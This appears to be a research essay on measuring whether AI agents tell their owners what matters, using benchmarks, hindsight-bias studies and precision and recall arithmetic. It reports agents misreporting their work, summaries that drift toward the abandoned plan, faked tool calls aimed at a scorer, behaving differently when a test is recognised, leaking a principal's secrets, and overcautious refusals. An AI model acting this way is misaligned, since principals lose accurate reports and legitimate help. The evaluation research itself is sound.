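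The safest approach is to withhold the outcome from the reviewing model altogether. Jhang credits Christian and Mazor with distinguishing between withholding information and telling a model to ignore it. Their paper, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), is about discrimination and flattery, but the distinction matters just as much here.

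### Making the review fairer

An agent can record what it knew about each matter, how likely it thought harm was and why it stayed silent. This takes almost no effort and gives a reviewer the evidence Easterbrook asked for, recorded at the time. But the agent might write its reasons to look good, so the software should also save the original notices, with dates, where the agent can't change them, including any the agent never opened.

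Good records aren't enough by themselves, since both groups in the flood experiment had nearly the same evidence.

Hiding the outcome deals with the bias more directly. Courts can hardly do this, because jurors know that a trial means something has gone wrong. An owner can do it by giving a reviewer the ten harmful matters mixed with 90 harmless ones, each with only the documents that existed when the agent decided. The reviewer must not already know about the losses, which rules out the owner. A language model reviewer may also know the outcome from its training data if, for example, the press reported the product withdrawal.

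Removing later information works better than telling reviewers to disregard it. Guthrie describes an experiment by Landsman and Rakos in which Ohio judges considered whether a fuel can was defective. None of the judges who saw only the basic facts held the manufacturer liable, but 25% of those who also knew about a later recall letter did, even though the court had excluded the letter from evidence.

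The drawback is that outcomes can expose causes nobody had suspected, such as the misread date format. The reviewer should therefore record her judgment first, then learn what happened and investigate.

Random sampling shows how the agent performs when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a reviewer picks 100 of the 1,000 unreported matters at random and decides that the agent should have reported three. The best estimate for the full thousand is then about 30, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 85. Sampling is poor at finding rare, grave mistakes. If the agent made two in the thousand, a sample of 100 would miss both 81% of the time, so the reviewer should check a larger share of the matters with high stakes. She should also sample the reports the agent sent and count the needless ones, because otherwise the developer can still improve the agent's score by making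 it report more.

The owner can also compare the number of bad outcomes with the number the agent predicted. If the agent gave each of 1,000 unrelated matters a 1% chance of ending badly, about four to 16 bad outcomes would be unremarkable. Thirty would suggest that it underestimates risk, even if she can't fault any single decision.

If a threshold is agreed beforehand, the reviewer can ask the narrower question of whether the agent followed it. Courts do something similar in medical malpractice cases when they ask whether a doctor followed customary practice, not whether the treatment now looks wise. Suppose the owner has told her agent to report any risk of losing $15,000 or more if its probability is at least 2%. The agent that found a 5% chance of losing $150,000 and didn't report it broke that rule, whether or not the maker withdrew the product.

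If the agent had estimated the chance at 1%, it would have followed the rule by staying silent, and the reviewer would have to judge whether 1% was a reasonable estimate. Hindsight can distort that judgment too, so the reviewer should make it without knowing the outcome. Thresholds that don't depend on an estimate, such as a missed date or a price rise above a fixed amount, largely avoid the problem.

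After losing $150,000, the owner may well lower the threshold to 1%. She is entitled to do so, but the new threshold shouldn't count as proof that the agent was wrong under the old one. American courts similarly refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as evidence of negligence, because doing so would give defendants a reason to leave the danger in place.

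## Whether language-model agents can tell what a principal would consider important

An owner deciding whether to rely on an agent wants to know how well it recognises what matters to her. A fair review of past omissions comes too late to help with that decision.

To report the data move, the agent has to recognize from a table in a supplier's notice that the firm's records are going abroad. It has to predict that this owner would care, perhaps because she promised a client that its records would stay in the country. It then has to choose to tell her, and do so while she can still object. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and on tasks that differ from handling an owner's email.

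### Noticing

The SEC staff's comments on filings by companies preparing to sell shares to the public show what professional readers think is missing from a document. If a company attributed 40% revenue growth to strong demand without explaining what drove it, the staff would ask for details. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 380 rounds of this correspondence, from 96 companies, into a test for AI agents. One agent played the reviewer and had to find the problems in the filing without seeing the staff's comments. A second agent played the company's lawyer, requested missing facts and revised the filing.

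The SEC staff's comments contained 6,099 requirements. The best system met 28.0% of them and fully resolved 20.8% of the comments. These figures understate how much the reviewer noticed, because a requirement counted as met only if the lawyer made the right change in the right document. The staff also comment on clarity and compliance with particular rules, so a missed comment isn't always a missed material fact.

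The system improved with experience by turning the graded results from each batch of cases into written guidance for later batches. Without this guidance, it met only 24.3% of the requirements. The guidance added 5.8% to the total cost. An owner's comments on past reports could teach her agent in a similar way.

Models did much worse on misleading passages from real fraud cases. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) took 294 passages from companies that the SEC later penalised and asked eight models whether each was misleading. GPT-5.5 flagged 4.1% of them, the same share as a small Qwen model. A larger Qwen model with reasoning turned on did best, flagging 24.5%.

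The models saw only the company's original passage, but the label "misleading" was based on what investigators and corrected accounts revealed later. A careful human reader might also have found nothing wrong with many of these passages, and the study didn't test human readers for comparison. When models saw the original and corrected figures beside management's explanation, GPT-5.5 and four others recognised all 34 explanations as misleading. Neither test included honest examples, so a model that called everything misleading would have had a perfect score.

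### Predicting what this principal cares about

An agent that notices a fact must also judge its importance, and models' judgments can differ as much as auditors' do. In *Testing Gen AI platforms*, Pierpoint (2025) gave Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 the accounts of an invented luxury retailer and asked them to set audit materiality. Claude used 5% of pre-tax profit, while Copilot used 0.75% of revenue, and the resulting thresholds varied a lot. One model also chose a working threshold suited to a low-risk client, overlooking a new finance director and high turnover among the finance staff. This was a single trial with models that are now old. The accounting partners in Moriarity and Barron's experiment didn't agree on a base figure either.

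On some subjects, models agree with one another far more than people do. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, put questions from existing investor surveys to ten models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek, and told each to answer as a professional portfolio manager. On a scale from 0 to 4, the models rated the financial importance of eight environmental and social topics at 2.84 on average, while real managers rated it at 2.29. The gap was widest for environmental topics such as greenhouse gas emissions, which the models rated at 3.41 and the managers at 2.50.

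The lack of variety in the models' answers is a bigger problem for an agent than the higher average. A third of the human managers would not give up any return for environmental or social benefits, but none of the models gave that answer. When the models answered as ordinary American investors, their forecasts of long-term returns had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, compared with four to five points for people. An agent relying on these defaults would send much the same reports to an owner who cares about emissions as to one who doesn't.

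Li and Yu gave the models a job title but no information about the individual manager, so their study shows the models' default assumptions. Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 people's income, gender and age, and its predictions of their investment preferences had a correlation of about 0.7 with their actual answers. Without those details, GPT-4's answers mostly resembled those of young men with high incomes. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), and two owners of the same age, gender and income can still disagree about a supplier.

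The closest evidence on individual preferences is Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' household experiment, in which an agent that could ask questions satisfied just over half of a simulated user's preferences. But an agent deciding whether to report something has to rely mainly on what its principal has already said and done, such as the owner's old remark about the supplier she dislikes.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't show whether its answer suits a particular person. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran three older OpenAI models 50 times each on financial tasks. When the models classified the tone of sentences that human experts disagreed about, each model's answers matched across runs at least 96.8% of the time. A model could be just as consistent in telling every owner that a 4% price rise doesn't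 matter, including owners who would consider it important.

### Choosing to tell

A customer asked a shop's AI agent to cancel a garden hose from a pending order, but the shop could cancel only the whole order. In one run, the agent explained this, and the customer decided to keep everything. In another, the agent had to write private notes with a "think" tool before replying. It didn't mention the restriction when it asked her to confirm the cancellation, and she confirmed.

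The customer was a simulation in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, which sorts the facts an agent should disclose into five kinds:

- **State corrections** fix a user's false belief, for example that an order was cancelled when it was delivered.
- **Options** are the choices available to the user.
- **Constraints** are rules that limit those choices, such as the one about whole orders.
- **Consequences** include refunds, charges and effects that the user can't reverse.
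- **Proactively retrieved information** is what the agent looked up and passed on without a request.

The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b on retail, airline and phone tasks. Requiring the models to think had no consistent effect. It helped gpt-oss-120b with retail tasks and raised GPT-4.1's success rate on airline tasks from 44% to 52%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 43% to 35%. Agents that thought more did not reliably write longer replies to the user.

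To test whether missing facts caused failures, the researchers collected 214 runs in which GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1 had failed a retail or airline task with compulsory thinking. They compared each with a run that had succeeded at the same task without compulsory thinking. They then returned to the user's last decision before the agent first changed an order or booking. A model rewrote the agent's message at that point to include facts that only the successful run had disclosed, and the conversation continued from there.

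| What the rewritten message added | First change corrected | Whole task rescued |
|---|---|---|
| More words, no missing facts | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The agent's private notes from the failed run | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| The missing facts | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Notes from a successful run with thinking | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Supplying the missing facts nearly doubled the share of runs in which the agent's first change became correct, but made little difference to whether the whole task succeeded. For DeepSeek-V3.1 on retail tasks, padding turned more than twice as many failed runs into successes as the facts did. So omitted facts cause some wrong actions but explain only a minority of the failures. The facts most often missing were state corrections and constraints.

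A short instruction to disclose relevant facts before asking the user to decide also helped. With compulsory thinking, it raised GPT-4o's overall success from 52.3% to 57.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59.2% to 62.6%. These gains mostly made up for the drop caused by compulsory thinking, since the two models had scored 57.8% and 64.7% with neither compulsory thinking nor the instruction. For agents that weren't using the tool, the instruction raised GPT-4o's success by 2.8 points and barely raised DeepSeek-V3.1's.

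These customers were present and about to make a decision, which makes it easier for an agent to recognise what they need. The owner of the software budget isn't expecting a message when the data notice arrives, so her agent has to decide to contact her.

An agent may also need to tell its principal what it couldn't see. In *Partial Evidence Bench*, Tallam (2026) gave models business questions but hid some of the documents. In one case, the visible memos supported buying a company, while a restricted annex revealed an uninsured liability. A visible tracking document stated that it excluded restricted material, so the model had enough information to detect that its evidence was incomplete. In exploratory tests on company purchases, GPT-4o presented an incomplete answer as complete in about 5% of the incomplete cases, and a version of Claude Opus never did.

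That result is less impressive than it sounds because 21 of the 24 purchase tasks were incomplete, so a model could do well by always warning that something was missing. Tallam therefore also scored how well each model identified the gap. This matters because an owner can act on "I couldn't open the annex on liabilities" but gets no help from a routine disclaimer. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus scored 0.74, GPT-4o 0.65 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 0.35.

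### Why leaving out most actions may be harmless

AI coding agents usually finish by summarising their work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with the recorded actions in 5,115 sessions with real developers, most of them using Claude Code. On average, the summary left out 90.6% of what the agent had done. A model that read only the summary could reconstruct about a fifth of the activity.

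Most of this omission occurs because the summaries are short. The median session had 59 actions, the median summary made four claims, and the study matched each claim to at most one action. A session with those numbers would have an omission rate of at least 55/59, or 93%, however well the agent chose its claims. If "Fixed the login error" described 20 searches, edits and tests, 19 of them would count as omitted.

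The omission rate gives opening an email the same weight as losing $900. If the software agent takes 59 steps in a month and reports only that it missed a cancellation date, its omission rate is 98%. If it instead reports 20 routine payments and leaves out the missed date, the rate falls to 66%, but the report is much worse.

The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, after adjusting for session and report length. This is weak evidence that the summaries left out something the developer needed, since people also change code that works.

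More worryingly, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of the work it had done. A principal who approved a plan would often want to know that the agent had abandoned part of it. But the comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading and writing. Departures from the plan also did not predict whether developers later changed the code, so many departures were probably sensible adjustments that nobody needed to hear about.

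### Tests of loyalty

The overclaiming studies suggest that an agent can know a fact matters and still keep it from its principal. Existing tests of loyalty mostly don't measure whether agents do this.

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) wrote a contract that sets out an agent's duties, including disclosure, and tested GPT-4o-mini on 47 scenarios with those duties in its instructions. GPT-4o judged the answers. The agent passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In each failure, it refused to do something it should have done. For example, it would not recommend a restaurant because its instructions authorised purchases only from certain shops.

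Greenwood defines under-disclosure as going ahead without telling the principal a material fact she needed for an informed decision. The main results don't score it separately, and an agent could pass without disclosing everything it should. In one scenario, the agent was supposed to disclose any commercial links when recommending a television. Its answer didn't mention them explicitly, but the judge passed it with a score of 0.5. The pass rates are also weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. The excessive caution is still a useful warning to anyone who plans to write many duties into an agent's instructions.

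*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents protect a principal from other people. In one negotiation over a flat, GPT-5.5 told the other side the renter's budget and lease constraints. The paper measures leakage with a score that gives more weight to more damaging facts. Across the tests, the score was 19.3% for GPT-5.5 and 11.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained three small models against an AI opponent that tried to infer the principal's secrets from each reply. Llama 3.1 8B's leakage fell from 37.0% to 5.6%, and it became slightly better at the task.

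This training teaches an agent what not to tell a counterparty. When the trained agents still leaked information, it was often because they added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for, but the owner might want such facts in a report to her. The study didn't test whether the training also made agents less forthcoming with their own principals, so a developer using this method should check.

The method could also be used to train an agent to disclose information. A developer could give the agent's report to a second model playing the owner, and reward the agent if that model can work out what she needs to decide. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, leakage was 22.6 points higher when replies were scored against a fixed list of secrets, without the opponent's attempt to infer them. Rewarding an agent based on what the reader can infer may likewise work better than checking its report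 against a list of required facts.

### Telling in time

There is the least evidence about timing. *Thinking Is Not Telling* comes closest to testing it. It added the missing facts just before the user's last decision, when they could still affect what the agent did, but it didn't measure whether agents that disclosed a fact tended to do so too late. The database agents that Kaya and colleagues tested often ran out of turns before they could report any damage, but the researchers had set that limit.

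An agent that handles email continuously can misjudge when to report something. It may save a notice for the monthly summary, overlooking that the period for objecting ends next week. A test that shows an agent one document and asks for an immediate answer can't detect this mistake.

### How far newer models change the picture

Developers have since replaced most of these models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 are at least a year and a half old, and OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 models that Jhang used to study hindsight. Newer models can handle longer tasks, so they will probably miss fewer notices buried in an inbox. The older models' low scores shouldn't count as evidence that agents can't do this.

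A more capable model isn't necessarily better at choosing what to tell its principal. GPT-5.5 did no better than a small Qwen model at flagging misleading passages. In Smyth and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts of most of their incomplete reviews. Cheong and colleagues doubt whether agents can fulfil the duty to inform, so this ability needs to be tested directly on current systems.

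### Measuring the skill directly

A good test would start with someone other than the agent listing every matter that came up in a real firm's emails, contracts and payments over several months. The list has to include matters from documents the agent never opened, because otherwise the test would miss what the agent failed to notice.

The owner would then rate each matter before learning how it turned out, saying whether she wanted to know about it, by when, and what she might have done. She should see the original documents, not the agent's summaries, and she shouldn't know which matters the agent reported, because an owner who has read an agent's reports could easily start to share its priorities. Li and Yu found that after stock analysts started using language models, they became more favourable towards companies with good environmental and social records, though analysts who adopt these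 tools may differ from others in other ways.

Separately, a panel of people who run similar firms would judge what a reasonable person in her position would consider important. They would know about her promise to the client, but not that she dislikes a particular supplier. If the agent reports nearly everything the panel chose but misses matters that only the owner chose, it has good general judgment but doesn't know her well enough. If it misses the panel's choices too, learning more about her won't be enough.

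Because competent people disagree about materiality, an agent should not have to match every rating. A human assistant with the same files could do the same task for comparison. The owner could also rate the matters again a month later, without seeing her first answers. If she repeats only 17 of her 20 "important" ratings, an agent that matched 17 of the 20 would have done as well as she did.

The developer could then find out where the agent goes wrong by following the important matters through each step. The numbers here are invented:

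| Step | Important matters remaining |
|---|---|
| Present in the firm's files | 20 |
| Agent opened the document | 19 |
| A copy of the agent, when asked, said the owner would care | 18 |
| Agent reported the matter | 16 |
| Report arrived while the owner could still act | 12 |

This agent is good at noticing and predicting, but a quarter of its useful reports arrive too late. Better deadlines would help it more than a smarter model would. Asking the agent questions during the work would remind it to report, so the developer has to question a copy of it afterwards.

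### Counting misses and needless reports

Suppose the firm's files contain 200 matters and the owner rates 20 as important. The agent reports 30 matters, including 16 of those 20. Its *recall*, the share of important matters that it reports, is 16/20, or 80%. Its *precision*, the share of its reports that are important, is 16/30, or 53%.

A second agent reports 60 matters and catches 19 of the important ones.

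| | First agent | Second agent | An agent that reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Important matters missed | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Needless reports | 14 | 41 | 0 |
| Recall | 80% | 95% | 0% |
| Precision | 53% | 32% | Undefined |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 182 (91%) | 158 (79%) | 180 (90%) |

The share of correct decisions is a poor guide, because it ranks an agent that never reports anything well above the one that catches 19 of the 20 important matters. To choose between the first two agents, the owner has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *N* the cost of a needless report. The first agent costs 4*M* + 14*N* and the second *M* + 41*N*, so the first is better when

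4M + 14N < M + 41N, which simplifies to M < 9N.

If each needless report wastes $25 of the owner's time, the first agent is better when a miss costs less than $225. At $100 a miss, the first agent's mistakes cost $750 and the second's cost $1,125. At $900 a miss, the first agent's mistakes cost $3,950 and the second's cost $1,925, so the second agent is better even though it sends 41 needless reports.

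The second agent sends 30 more reports than the first and catches three more important matters. The other 27 extra reports are needless, which gives the ratio of nine needless reports for each additional important matter caught. The extra reports are worth sending if one miss is worse than nine needless reports.

Researchers often combine recall and precision into a single score, F1, which is twice the number of important matters reported, divided by the sum of the number of reports and the number of important matters. The first agent scores 32/50, or 0.64, and the second 38/80, or 0.48. The first agent's F1 is higher whether a miss costs $100 or $100,000, so the score can't replace the owner's decision about costs.

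The calculation also assumes that she reads every report. If the second agent's extra reports cut the share she reads carefully from 90% to 75%, she would learn of about 14 important matters from either agent. A test should therefore measure how many reports she reads.

Assigning the same cost to every miss is another simplification, because the second agent's only miss could be the possible $150,000 loss, while the first agent's four could be $900 mistakes. With only 20 important matters, luck also has a large effect on measured recall. An agent with a measured recall of 80% could plausibly have a true recall from about 56% to 94%, so a developer would need several hundred important matters, probably from many firms, to compare good agents reliably.

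We can again use Cohen's kappa to compare the first agent with people. The agent and the owner agree on 91% of the matters and would agree on 78% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.59. If a human assistant's kappa with the same owner is also about 0.6, the agent chooses about as well as the assistant.

### What can spoil the results

A model can be a poor substitute for human raters, though developers will be tempted to use one because ratings by people are expensive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the two on 99 claims from coding agents' summaries. A person who read the records found that the agents' actions supported 36% of the claims, while the grading model accepted 67%. Agreement between them was low (kappa = 0.185), and most of the model's errors favoured the agents. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts on whether claims were true.

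Model graders can do better. Huang and colleagues had four people rate 120 cases, and their ratings correlated with the grading model's scores at 0.74 to 0.93. Using a different grading model changed the agents' scores but not their ranking. A grader that recognises a leaked budget may still be bad at judging what an owner would want to know, so the developer should check it against the owner's ratings. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how well their grader agreed with people, which leaves some doubt about the *FilingLoop* scores.

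Some measures reward an agent for writing more. It can reduce its omission rate by listing every file it opened, and it can reach 100% recall by reporting all 200 matters. Counting needless reports removes much of this advantage. *Thinking Is Not Telling* uses another safeguard, comparing an informative message with one that is merely longer. Messages containing the missing facts rescued 20% of the failed runs, but padded messages rescued 19%, so without this comparison the facts might have been credited with the whole effect.

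A measure can also reward an agent for writing less. Huang and colleagues scored how well evidence supported each reason an agent gave for its decision. Scores rose after training partly because agents gave fewer reasons, and so fewer weak ones. Similarly, an agent scored only on precision could get a perfect score by reporting one obvious matter a year.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents faked tool calls because they expected a scorer to read the transcripts. An invented inbox with one suspicious notice among ten dull ones is fairly easy to recognise as a test, and an agent may report more carefully there than in ordinary work. Scoring real work after the agent has finished largely avoids this problem, provided the agent cannot tell which months the developer will examine.

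Real work may contain too few serious matters to test an agent, so a developer might have to plant some. She can then compare how often the agent reports planted matters with how often it reports similar ones that arose naturally. If it reports 95% of the planted data moves but only 70% of the real ones, either it recognises the test or the planted notices are too obvious. In both cases, the owner should expect a reporting rate closer to 70% in real work.
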